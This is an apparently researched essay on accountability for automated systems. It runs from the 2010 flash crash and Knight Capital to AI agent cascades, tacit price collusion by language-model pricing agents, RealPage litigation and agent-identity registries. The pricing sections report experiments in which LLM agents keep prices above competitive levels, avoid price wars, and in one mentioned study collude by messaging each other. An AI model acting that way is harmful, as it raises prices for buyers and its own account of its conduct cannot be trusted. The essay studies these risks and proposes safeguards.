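The fall spread from futures to shares because some traders bought the cheap futures and sold matching shares or funds. Many firms had also set their systems to stop when prices moved unusually fast, so a person could check for bad data. Each firm's precaution was sensible, but when many firms stopped at once, few buyers remained. Some orders were then matched with "stub quotes", which SIFMA (2020), a securities industry association, describes as placeholder prices of as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. Firms with a duty to quote prices posted them without expecting anyone to accept. B2C2's fallback price of 10 bitcoin caused trouble in much the same way.

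After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made at prices at least 60% away from the last price at 2:40. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got the share back, but someone who had sold one for $17 was left with a $23 loss.

The cancellations could also hurt people who had bought during the crash. Suppose a trader bought that share at $15 and resold it at $30 a minute later. The exchange would cancel the purchase but not the sale, so the trader would have to buy another share to deliver, probably for close to $40. The regulators' staff warned that uncertainty about cancellations can make traders less willing to buy, which can worsen a fall in prices.

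### The search for someone to blame

The joint report gave the fund's sell order the main role in the crash. CME Group (2010), which runs the Chicago exchange, objected the next day. It noted that the order made up 1.3% of that day's E-mini trading and less than 5% of sales in the worst three and a half minutes. More than half of the order went through while prices were rising again. CME considered the order legitimate and thought the fund had entered it in a normal way.

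Those percentages make the order look less important than it probably was. Total sales included all the contracts that trading programs were passing back and forth, whereas the fund was selling contracts that somebody else had to hold. CME also had an interest in how the crash was explained. After prosecutors charged a trader over the crash in 2015, CME Group (2015) said that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market didn't cause the crash. That is hard to reconcile with the joint report, which starts its account with a futures order.

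High-frequency traders were also obvious suspects. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) compared E-mini trades on 6 May with those on the three previous days, and found that the most active of these traders didn't change how they traded when prices fell. It is therefore hard to accuse them of doing anything unusual, but habits that are harmless when there are plenty of buyers can do damage when there are few. Dhanoa suggests that the problem might never have arisen with only one algorithm in the market, because it came from programs reacting to one another while each followed its code.

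When the joint report came out, Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". Five years later, the authorities nevertheless named a culprit when British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded futures from London, at the request of the US Department of Justice.

Sarao had used a program that placed four to six very large sell orders at slightly different prices. He meant to cancel them, and the program kept moving them so that nobody could accept them. This is called spoofing. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices, and the spoofer profits from the change. The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao had used the program on more than 400 trading days and had made over $40 million from E-mini trading in five years.

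In November 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a separate civil case, he admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million in penalties and repayments and banned him from trading. On the day of the crash, the program's orders made up 20 to 29% of all E-mini sell orders on the book.

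According to the order, Sarao's fake orders contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. The order contains no claim that Sarao alone caused the crash. Regulators had earlier linked this imbalance to a loss of buyers, which contributed to the crash along with other events. No trial tested these links, because Sarao settled. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall began. This makes the connection less direct, though the orders could already have driven buyers away.

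Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested the theory against every change in the E-mini order book, millisecond by millisecond. They found a large imbalance far from the current price, where Sarao placed orders, but hardly any relationship between such imbalances and later prices. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash and found the official account of the large sell order consistent with the data. They argued that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, nobody, including Sarao, could have foreseen it. Sarao allegedly ran the program on hundreds of other days without a crash, which supports their argument.

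They were also cautious about their own conclusions, because nobody can rerun that afternoon's trading and researchers can't see the code of the other programs that were trading. If some of those programs were checking for imbalances far from the current price, Sarao's orders might have mattered after all. They wrote that any of millions of actions that day could have set off the fall.

The five-second pause is a plausible but unproven explanation for the recovery. Aldrich and his co-authors found that public reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund were arriving later and later during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labeled as late, and prices started to recover at almost the same time. The label may have helped by warning traders that the prices were old, or the delay may just have been a symptom of heavy trading.

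Sarao received a year of home detention in January 2020, after four months in a London jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that prosecutors had asked the judge for leniency because of his "extraordinary cooperation" in other cases. Sarao deserved punishment for deceiving other traders, but his conviction doesn't explain the crash. No one compensated investors who sold at a 50% loss, because their trades fell short of the threshold for cancellation.

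### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A 2012 failure at Knight Capital, a large American broker, was much easier to explain than the flash crash. Knight had updated its software for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange, but the update didn't reach one of its eight servers, which still held old code. When the market opened on 1 August, customer orders activated that code, which couldn't detect when an order was complete and kept sending more orders.

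Knight sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Its staff searched for the fault while trading continued, and made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute of the failure.

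Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC accepted that Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, but said they had still given it a chance to fix the problem. According to Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight's tool for monitoring its financial risk wasn't connected to the system that sent orders, so it couldn't stop them when losses passed a limit.

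Knight bore almost the whole loss. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%, so those who had profited from Knight's mistake in other stocks kept the money. Knight needed emergency funding from investors within days. The SEC also fined it $12 million.

The two events were different kinds of failure, though they looked similar to anyone watching prices. Knight's was a fast error with one source, and disconnecting its servers would have stopped the harm immediately. The flash crash was a cascade, in which one program's output triggered harmful actions by others. Waddell & Reed could have stopped its program at 2:41, but nobody knows whether that would have stopped the cascade.

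A company that makes a fast error can investigate itself, and has good reason to if it bears the loss. In a cascade, each firm can reasonably explain its own conduct without explaining the crash. The fund was protecting its investments, the high-frequency traders were trading as usual, and the firms that stopped trading were checking their data. Only the exchanges and regulators could see how these decisions interacted, and only they could change the rules for everyone.

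### Safeguards that don't depend on finding a culprit

American regulators changed those rules while the causes were still in dispute. In November 2010 the SEC banned stub quotes, so firms with a duty to quote prices had to keep them reasonably close to the market. The exchanges also introduced automatic price limits on individual shares, known as limit up-limit down. For large companies, the limit is usually 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes. If the average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42, so Accenture's shares could not have fallen to one cent under these limits. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, the exchanges stop trading in that share for five minutes.

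The exchanges also set their cancellation rules in advance. Under thresholds that took effect in September 2010, if a disturbance affected more than 20 stocks, the exchanges would cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price. Knight therefore had little room to argue for more cancellations. Its trading partners knew roughly which trades would stand, and Knight had to accept those trades.

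The rule that Knight broke requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* explains that the SEC adopted the rule in 2010 to protect the broker, other traders and the financial system, and that Knight's was the first case under it.

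This approach holds companies responsible for maintaining safeguards rather than for the harmful act itself. To penalise Sarao for spoofing, the authorities had to establish that he meant to cancel the orders. With Knight, the SEC only had to show that the company lacked adequate controls, not that anyone had intended the flood of orders or foreseen the fault on the eighth server. A broker can break this rule on a day when nothing goes wrong, so regulators can act before anyone is harmed. A company also can't excuse itself by saying its software was unpredictable, since its duty is to limit what the software can do.

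A company can have the required safeguard on paper and still not be protected. The rule was already in force when Knight failed, but Knight's risk tool wasn't connected to anything that could have helped. The $12 million fine was also small compared with the $460 million loss, which must have frightened other brokers far more. If a company's errors mostly hurt strangers, the fine alone would have to deter other companies.

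Automatic halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, a day of heavy selling, the new price limits triggered nearly 1,300 halts. Many were in funds that hold shares, and traders struggled to value a fund when some of the shares it held had stopped trading. Halting trading in one security can therefore cause confusion in another, much as the firms' separate precautions did in 2010.

### Could the same safeguards work for AI agents?

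One company's faulty shopping agent could fail much as Knight's software did, and the remedy would be similar. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent misreads a confirmation message and keeps ordering the same 50 laptops. The retailer could cap the agent's spending per hour, block duplicate orders and connect its monitoring to a switch that stops the agent. If it had done none of this, it would have little excuse, and even less if warnings had been arriving in an inbox that nobody read.

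A cascade among several companies' agents would be harder to control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides deployments by who can set the rules. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent. In a "federated" system, several organisations accept common rules, as brokers do on an exchange. On the open internet, agents may have no common authority. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between agents where no single organisation's controls can reach them.

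Each of the main market safeguards depends on somebody being in a position to operate it:

| Market safeguard | Who operates it | Nearest equivalent for AI agents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | The exchange | A marketplace suspends deals when orders or prices jump | Nobody can suspend deals made elsewhere |
| Cancellation threshold | The exchange, under published rules | A marketplace says in advance which deals it will undo | Many goods have no agreed reference price |
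| Checks before an order | The broker | A deployer or payment service blocks unusual purchases | No general duty to make such checks |

Payment networks may come closest to a central operator, since purchases from many different shops pass through them. They could slow payments if thousands of agents suddenly started buying the same product. But they can see only the payments, not the messages that led to them, so they might stop an ordinary sale or miss a false product description that was spreading from shop to shop. A model provider could stop every agent running on its model, but that would also interrupt a great many harmless purchases.

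In 2010, the SEC had no single record of orders across all the American stock exchanges. In 2012 it ordered the industry to build one, which it could do because it had power over every exchange. Nobody has that power over all the companies whose agents might deal with each other online, and those companies' clocks may not match, as in Ben's case.

Agents built on language models have the advantage of being slower than trading programs. They usually take seconds to respond, not milliseconds, so a cascade among them would probably last minutes or hours, giving people more time to act. But people would have to notice it first. Everyone can see a falling share price, while a false claim about a laptop's memory might pass through hundreds of shops without producing any unusual number.

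Whether an error dies out or spreads depends on how many agents receive it and how many act on it. Suppose each mistaken agent sends a false figure to ten others, and each of those has a 5% chance of believing it and passing it on to ten more. Each error then produces an average of 0.5 new errors (10 × 0.05), and the chain ends after an average of two errors, including the original. If the chance is 20%, each error produces an average of two more, and the tenth round would contain about 1,000 errors, even though agents reject four out of five false figures.

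A company that tests its agent alone would see an improvement from 20% to 8% as useful but unremarkable. In this chain, the same improvement would make an error disappear instead of grow. The calculation assumes that agents err independently and never run out of new agents to mislead. Among agents that share a model, the chance of error could be far above 20% for some messages.

Published figures of this kind for agents trading across companies are hard to find. In the 2026 study *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts and could run commands on a computer. They recorded unsafe practices passing from one agent to another, among other failures. The study details eleven cases, enough to show that unsafe practices can spread this way but not how often they do. Reid and colleagues also note gaps in the evidence about how multi-agent systems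 fail. The flash crash is therefore still a better-documented example of a cascade than anything involving language models, though the programs involved were much simpler.

Stock exchanges in 2010 also had time to cancel thousands of trades before the shares and money changed hands, because American share trades took three business days to settle. Quoine had no such delay, and B2C2 had already resold some of the bitcoin. A marketplace for AI agents could add a similar delay by holding payment and delivery for an hour after any unusual deal. Most people buying a laptop would hardly notice the wait, but it wouldn't suit someone who needed a taxi.

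## Pricing programs that raise prices without an agreement

Agents can cost buyers money while working exactly as intended, without the obvious signs of trouble seen in the flash crash. Suppose two shops sell the same laptop, and each tells a pricing agent to earn as much as possible in the long run. Each agent learns that the other shop matches every price cut, so both stop cutting. Ana pays $900 for a laptop that would have cost much less if the shops had competed. Neither agent broke an instruction or said anything false, and the shop owners have never spoken to each other.

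### Why the law looks for an agreement

Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, and California's Cartwright Act both prohibit agreements between businesses that restrain trade. If the two owners met and settled on $900, they would be breaking the law and could go to prison, but they usually aren't breaking it if each just sees the other's price and decides not to start a price war. Economists call the second case tacit collusion. Sellers keep prices above the competitive level without having agreed to, because each expects the others to respond to a price cut.

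Buyers may pay the same price whether or not sellers have agreed on it. The law treats the two cases differently partly because it is hard to say what sellers who made no agreement should have done instead. A judge can order competitors to stop meeting, but can hardly order a shop to ignore the price in its rival's window. This gap in the law also seemed tolerable because people find it hard to keep prices high without talking, especially when there are more than a few sellers, but pricing programs may be better at it.

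To see why a shop might not cut its price, suppose each laptop costs the shops $700. Every week 100 people want one, and none will pay more than $900. At equal prices, each shop gets 50 customers. A cheaper shop gains 15 customers for every $10 it charges below the other. If one shop cuts its price from $900 to $880, it sells 80 laptops in the first week. Then the other shop matches the price, and each sells 50 again.

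| Profit of one shop | Stays at $900 | Cuts to $880, then gets matched |
|---|---|---|
| First week | $10,000 | $14,400 |
| Each later week | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Total after 5 weeks | $50,000 | $50,400 |
| Total after 6 weeks | $60,000 | $59,400 |
| Total after a year | $520,000 | $473,400 |

The cut earns an extra $4,400 once and then costs $1,000 every week. Whether it pays depends on the shop's patience. If a dollar of profit next week is worth δ dollars to the shop today, staying at $900 is better when

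10,000/(1 − δ) ≥ 14,400 + 9,000δ/(1 − δ)

This holds if δ is at least about 0.81, and almost any business values next week's money at more than 81% of this week's. If the shops expected no response from each other, undercutting would stay profitable until the price fell to about $733. The customers would then save about $16,700 a week in total.

Faster matching strengthens the effect. If the other shop's program matches the cut after an hour instead of a week, the shop that cut its price stays ahead for about five hours rather than five weeks.

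### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed that simple programs could learn on their own to raise prices without an agreement. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for each price in each situation, tries prices partly at random and raises the scores of those that are profitable. They competed repeatedly in a simulated market and could not communicate.

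The pricing programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Nobody had programmed the punishment. The result held when the researchers varied costs, demand and the number of sellers.

It was less clear that this would happen in real markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that programs of this kind need long and costly training, and that competitors can easily exploit them. Language models don't have to learn pricing from nothing, so Fish and her co-authors tested them in nearly the same market.

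### Language models with ordinary instructions

Each run had two firms and 300 rounds. A separate agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 set each firm's price. In every round, each agent saw its own sales and profits and both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or price wars, or indicate that the competitor was also a program. The agents had no way to communicate except through their prices.

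The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both encouraged the agent to explore different strategies, and each added a line that a shopkeeper could write without thinking of price-fixing. The first said that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability", and the second said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

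Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The first led to much higher prices than the second, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and to profits close to the highest possible. The difference didn't come from new information, because when the researchers asked them, agents with the first version also knew that lower prices sell more.

The researchers repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. Given the first version of the instructions, it set prices about 22% above the competitive level. The table gives average prices over the last 50 rounds for a product that costs 1.00 to make.

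| Situation | Price |
|---|---|
| Normal competition | 1.47 |
| GPT-4 with the second instruction | 1.69 |
| GPT-5.2 with the first instruction | 1.79 |
| A monopolist controlling both firms | 1.92 |

The agents seem to set high prices partly to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 0.04 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. These effects are small, but they show that the agents' notes influenced their prices.

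The evidence of punishment is weaker. When the rival's price fell by $1, an agent with the first instruction lowered its own price by about 10 cents in the next round, and an agent with the second lowered it by about 2 cents. In the laptop example, by contrast, the other shop matched the whole cut. The agents may therefore have been avoiding price wars that their rivals would never have started. In a further test between a firm using the first instruction and one using the second, the one using the second charged less and earned more, though both prices stayed above the competitive level.

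It is hard to predict which wording in the agents' instructions will lower prices. The researchers tried telling agents that profit now is better than profit later, which should make a price cut more attractive. Average prices hardly changed (1.685 instead of 1.689), and the agents wrote about price wars more often. A merchant who asks the model whether it would collude may not get a reliable answer. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in 2024, it said it wouldn't.

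### How easily the high prices break down

These markets had only two sellers with similar agents, which makes tacit collusion easier. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied those conditions in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "impatient" agents to maximise it over a short one.

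| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

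Five sellers came close to normal competition, which should reassure someone buying a common laptop online more than someone choosing between the only two pharmacies in town. Customers also cannot rely on shops using different models to keep prices down, since the larger model led in setting the price and the smaller one followed. Impatience made a large difference here but not in the test by Fish and colleagues, perhaps because a short time horizon is a clearer instruction than a preference for early profit.

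Whether prices rise also depends on how a company connects the model to its prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. In theory, this should push prices down almost to cost, and with most older learning programs it did. Prices also fell that low when pairs of language-model agents saw only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing plans every 25 rounds. But agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high. When agents with different set-ups competed, one sometimes held a high price while the other regularly undercut it slightly, and both prices stayed well above cost.

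There is no field evidence yet about language models, but there is some about older pricing software. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, which found that such software raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This fits the laboratory results. The effect is probably real but limited to markets where a few sellers use similar programs and can clearly see one another's prices.

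### A shared supplier to sue

The law has had more success when competitors use the same company's software. RealPage, a Texas company, sold a program that recommended rents to landlords. ProPublica reports that the program used nonpublic data that competing landlords shared through it. Prosecutors also objected to features that limited rent decreases and to meetings where landlords exchanged sensitive information, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

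RealPage was easy to identify, had a contract with each landlord and handled all their data. Prosecutors could therefore argue that the landlords had coordinated through RealPage, even if they had never spoken to one another. The Justice Department's notice, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), describes a complaint that accused the company and six landlords of breaking Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

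RealPage settled in November 2025. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press, but it accepted a monitor for three years. It must stop using competitors' nonpublic data to calculate rents and training its models on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). The American Antitrust Institute, which favours strict enforcement, asked in *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) how these terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. A judge approved the deal in May 2026.

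Renters sued separately, and in October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million with RealPage, which supplied the pricing software, and a large group of landlords that used it (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). One landlord, LivCor, also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

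None of these settlements includes an admission of wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the companies had fixed rents. The renters received money but no public explanation of how much the software had raised their rent. The monitor and the limits on data still change how the software works for future renters.

### New rules that still require coordination

California extended its law to pricing software in all industries with AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's law covers only residential rents, according to *AB 325 and SB 763* by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more businesses use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The data don't have to be secret, so if both laptop shops rent the same pricing agent and it reads their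 public prices, the agent probably qualifies.

Under AB 325, using such an algorithm is illegal only as part of a conspiracy, or if someone coerces another business into adopting the recommended price. An early draft of the bill would have banned pricing algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data, but legislators dropped the ban, according to Morgan Lewis (2025). An analysis on the legal site Mondaq doubts that AB 325 prohibits anything that wasn't already illegal.

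More importantly, it changes what a plaintiff must allege at the start of a case. In federal court, plaintiffs generally have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. That is very hard with pricing agents, since two agents can arrive at the same price independently. In California, plaintiffs now only have to allege facts that make an agreement plausible. Ana's lawyers might therefore get far enough to demand the shops' instructions and logs, but they would still have to prove an agreement to win.

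Federal prosecutors have the same problem. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech for the Justice Department, Glad warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But to convict anyone, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that competitors agreed, according to another Mondaq article on the speech. No court has tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

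European law is a little broader because it also bans "concerted practices", in which businesses knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. It still requires some form of contact. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, the contact was a message from an online booking system telling Lithuanian travel agencies that discounts would be capped. The EU's highest court held that judges could presume an agency took part if it knew of the message and didn't distance itself from it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee, whose illegal conduct is the company's responsibility. This prevents a company from blaming its software, but it doesn't make independent pricing illegal.

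The UK's Competition and Markets Authority used similar reasoning in 2016, when it fined Trod, an online poster seller, for agreeing with a rival not to undercut each other on Amazon. The sellers had used repricing software to carry out the agreement. The authority can also act when there is no agreement. After investigating a whole market, it can order changes if some feature of that market harms competition, even if no company has broken the law.

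### When the agents have nothing in common

Suppose the two laptop shops use agents from different companies, and the agents never exchange a message. An investigator could easily identify both shops and trace every price. The logs might contain a note like one from the experiment by Fish and colleagues: "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". A human manager could write that in an email without breaking the law. Ana would therefore have no claim, even with complete records.

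California's AB 316, which bans the defence of blaming the AI, wouldn't help Ana either, because the shops don't need a defence until somebody can say what they did wrong. As with the losses from weak bargaining agents, she would probably never notice, because both shops would show the same ordinary price.

The Justice Department plans to keep watching for language models at the centre of pricing arrangements, according to MLex's *US DOJ enforcer says Antitrust Division thinking on AI pricing conspiracies* (2026). A company that sells the same model to two shops for their pricing agents might look like another RealPage, but RealPage used data from one landlord to advise another, and a company that only sells the model passes no data between the shops. Prices rose in the GPT-4 experiment even though the researchers kept the agents' requests out of the model's training data.

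Collusion is easier to deal with legally when the agents communicate. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models colluded by messaging each other. Those messages would be evidence of an agreement, and under the Commission's comparison with employees, each company would be responsible for what its agent wrote. A company faces much less legal risk if its agent keeps prices high without communicating with other agents.

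### Test the agents, ban some designs or accept the result

Legislators could require sellers to test their pricing agents before using them. A shop could run its agent in a simulated market against a copy of itself and a few common rivals, and change the instructions if prices settled far above the competitive level. Adding one sentence might be enough, since Keppo and colleagues found that explicit instructions against collusion affected the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The shop would have to test the new sentence too, because the attempt to make agents prefer early profit failed.

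A single shop can't test for everything, because the result also depends on its rivals' agents. Bichler and colleagues warn that checking the model and its instructions isn't enough. The shop also doesn't know the competitive price, which researchers can calculate only because they design the simulated market. One objection in principle is that a testing duty might require software to compete harder than people do, since the law lets human managers avoid price wars. The best reply is that a manager can't watch every rival and answer every price cut within the hour, so letting managers avoid price wars did much less harm.

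A ban on certain designs would be easier to enforce. The RealPage settlement already works like such a ban for one company. Banning the use of rivals' secret data makes sense because a shop can compete well without it. Banning the use of public prices has a drawback. Agents that see rivals' full price histories can keep prices high, but a shop needs to see a rival's discount to beat it. Bichler and colleagues also found that outcomes depend on combinations of designs, so a rule against one design might miss many harmful pairs.

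The remaining option is to accept that nobody is at fault. This is roughly the present law, and it is defensible while the evidence comes mainly from small simulated markets. Regulators could still address the high prices without blaming anyone. After the 2010 crash, stock exchanges got new safeguards while experts still disagreed about its cause, and British authorities can similarly change a market without finding a culprit. Keppo and colleagues suggest that officials who review mergers should also consider whether a deal would make the remaining sellers' pricing goals more alike.

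Of the three, a testing duty looks the most promising if it falls mainly on companies that supply pricing agents to many sellers. These suppliers can test how their agents behave against one another, which a shop can't, and spread the cost over all their customers. A supplier that found its agents charging 20% too much would have to fix them or explain why it hadn't. Like the rule that Knight Capital broke, such a duty would let a regulator act against missing safeguards without proving that anyone had agreed to anything.

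## Proposals to register, insure or hold accountable the agents themselves

A regulator can make a supplier test its pricing agents only if it knows who the supplier is. RealPage could be identified through its offices and customer contracts, but an agent in an online market may have neither, and its owner may prefer to stay hidden. Reid and colleagues classify agents by who can set rules for them, and describe how owners become harder to find as agents move beyond a single company's control.

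### From one company to the open internet

| Where the agents operate | What an investigator can use | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one organisation | Its own logs and staff accounts | That organisation |
| In a market with shared rules | A common register and the members' signed logs | The members and the market's operator |
| On the open internet | Whatever identity the other agent offers | Each organisation, for its own agents only |

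Inside one company, the usual problem is poor record-keeping. Several employees' agents may share one account, or one agent may serve many employees without recording whose task it was doing. Reid and colleagues think companies can fix this with mature technology by giving each running copy of an agent its own lasting ID and linking it to a named owner.

When several companies share a market, the operator can require them to register their agents and sign their records. This makes it possible to combine the companies' separate logs, but a signature doesn't prove that a recorded action happened.

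The operator can also settle disputes. In one of the study's examples, a company mistakenly sets its purchasing agent's spending limit at $20,000 instead of $10,000, then corrects it during the negotiation. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the corrected limit. The company can at least use the marketplace's dispute process, whereas it might have had no such process if the agents had met on the open internet.

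Nobody has the authority to issue identities to every agent on the open internet. A commercial platform can identify its own agents, but no one identifies an agent that somebody runs on a home computer, so that agent can break a deal and return under a new name. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It had more than 1.5 million agents, but the researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them.

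A company can still control what its own agents accept. It can treat every unknown agent as a possible attacker and give its own agents an identity that others can check, but it can't make unknown agents identify themselves.

### How China's scheme hides an owner's name

China has built a national system for linking agents to people, according to He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. They work for the organisations behind the system, and the lead author's company owns part of the venture that operates it, but they are frank about the system's weaknesses.

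He and colleagues start from the premise that a victim needs a defendant. Watching an agent closely, publishing its reputation or limiting what it can do may all help, but a court would still not know whom to order to pay. Commercial identity systems usually solve this by letting the platform see who owns each agent. He and colleagues want each agent linked to its owner without any business seeing the link, because platforms have often exploited what they know about people.

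An owner sets up an agent in four steps:

1. The owner proves their identity once, with a face check, to a national service run by the Ministry of Public Security. Companies use the national business register instead.
2. The service sends a reference number to the State Information Center, a public body under China's economic planning agency. It confirms that the owner is a real person but doesn't give the name.
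3. The owner registers each agent with the center, which issues a digital credential for it.
4. CNNIC, the body that manages China's .cn domain names, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.

When the agent contacts a shop that demands proof, it uses the credential to show that a verified person stands behind it. The shop keeps the proof but doesn't learn who the person is.

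| Who | What they know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The owner's name and reference number | Which agents the owner has |
| State Information Center | The reference number and the agents linked to it | The owner's name |
| CNNIC | The agent's address and public key | Who owns the agent |
| The shop | The agent's address and what it did there | Who owns the agent |

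Suppose an agent defrauds a shop in Shanghai. The shop gives the authorities its record of the agent's proof. The authorities order the State Information Center to hand over the reference number, then order the ministry to say whose number it is. Only the authorities see both answers, so the shop can't trace the owner itself and depends on officials being willing to pursue the case.

The division protects owners if someone hacks one agency or bribes an official there, but not against the state, which can order both agencies to cooperate. No technical barrier blocks an improper order, and the system doesn't tell the owner about a search. Each agency may log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs to check for abuse.

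He and his colleagues concede that a cryptographic design would resist abuse better. It could make a search mathematically impossible unless several bodies took part, though the state would probably have appointed those bodies. They chose not to build such a design because it would have meant re-engineering the national identity service.

### What is in force in China

Registration is voluntary in the system that He and colleagues propose. They say that no current law requires anyone to use it to link an agent to a person. The pressure to register would come from shops and other services that refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

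The parts of China's approach are at very different stages:

- **In force:** the national identity service for people, under Order No. 173 (2025), which took effect on 15 July 2025.
- **Guidance:** seven national standards on how agents connect, including one on identity codes. Organisations had issued codes to more than 2,000 agents by July 2026, according to 第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).
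- **Policy:** guidelines on agents that three government bodies issued in May 2026, as Yang (2026) reported in *China issues guidelines to regulate, promote AI agents*. The policy newsletter Geopolitechs notes that they discuss research into registration platforms and digital identities for agents.
- **Built, but not clearly launched:** the system that He and colleagues describe. They expected it to open to the public between July and September 2026, but there seems to be no public report that it did.

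The standards are at least as much about business as about accountability. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that the framework aims to cut costs and improve security so that more companies will adopt agents.

Other Chinese identity systems have appeared since. In October, a government research institute began a trial of its own identity network and invited companies to join, according to Securities Times (2026). In the same month, IT168 (2026) reported that CNNIC and Alibaba's cloud business had launched a platform that gives agents "digital passports" based on domain names. A forum in Wuzhen unveiled another registration platform on 4 November, according to Science and Technology Daily (2026). If these systems don't recognise one another's identities, an investigator may have to search several registers before finding an owner.

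### American and Singaporean approaches

The United States and Singapore have started with the companies that use agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft paper discusses how existing identity standards could link an agent's actions to a person. Because this work starts inside organisations, it would help a company find out which employee's agent placed an order, but it wouldn't help Ana find out who owns a stranger's agent.

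Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the government published in January 2026, is also voluntary. It advises companies to limit an agent's powers before using it, make particular people accountable for it and tell users what they are responsible for. A register like China's can identify an agent's owner, but the owner may be a company with thousands of employees. Making particular people accountable establishes who there has to explain what happened.

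The Linux Foundation's Agent Name Service, an industry project, comes closer to dealing with strangers. It would use the internet's domain name system instead of a central register, according to Biometric Update's *Linux Foundation unveils DNS-based identity standard for AI agents*. Ana could use it to confirm that an agent comes from a certain shop's website. That is useful if she knows the shop, but a fraudster can also own a website, often without showing a name publicly.

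### Privacy, foreign agents and false registration

Privacy is the most serious objection to a state register. The State Information Center doesn't know an owner's name, but it can see which agents belong to the same person. Services can also compare their records of an agent, since its address is the same everywhere. If an agent booked one family's doctor's appointments, those records would soon reveal whose it was. He and colleagues warn that a government might begin by tracing serious criminals and later use the same power for minor offences or routine surveillance.

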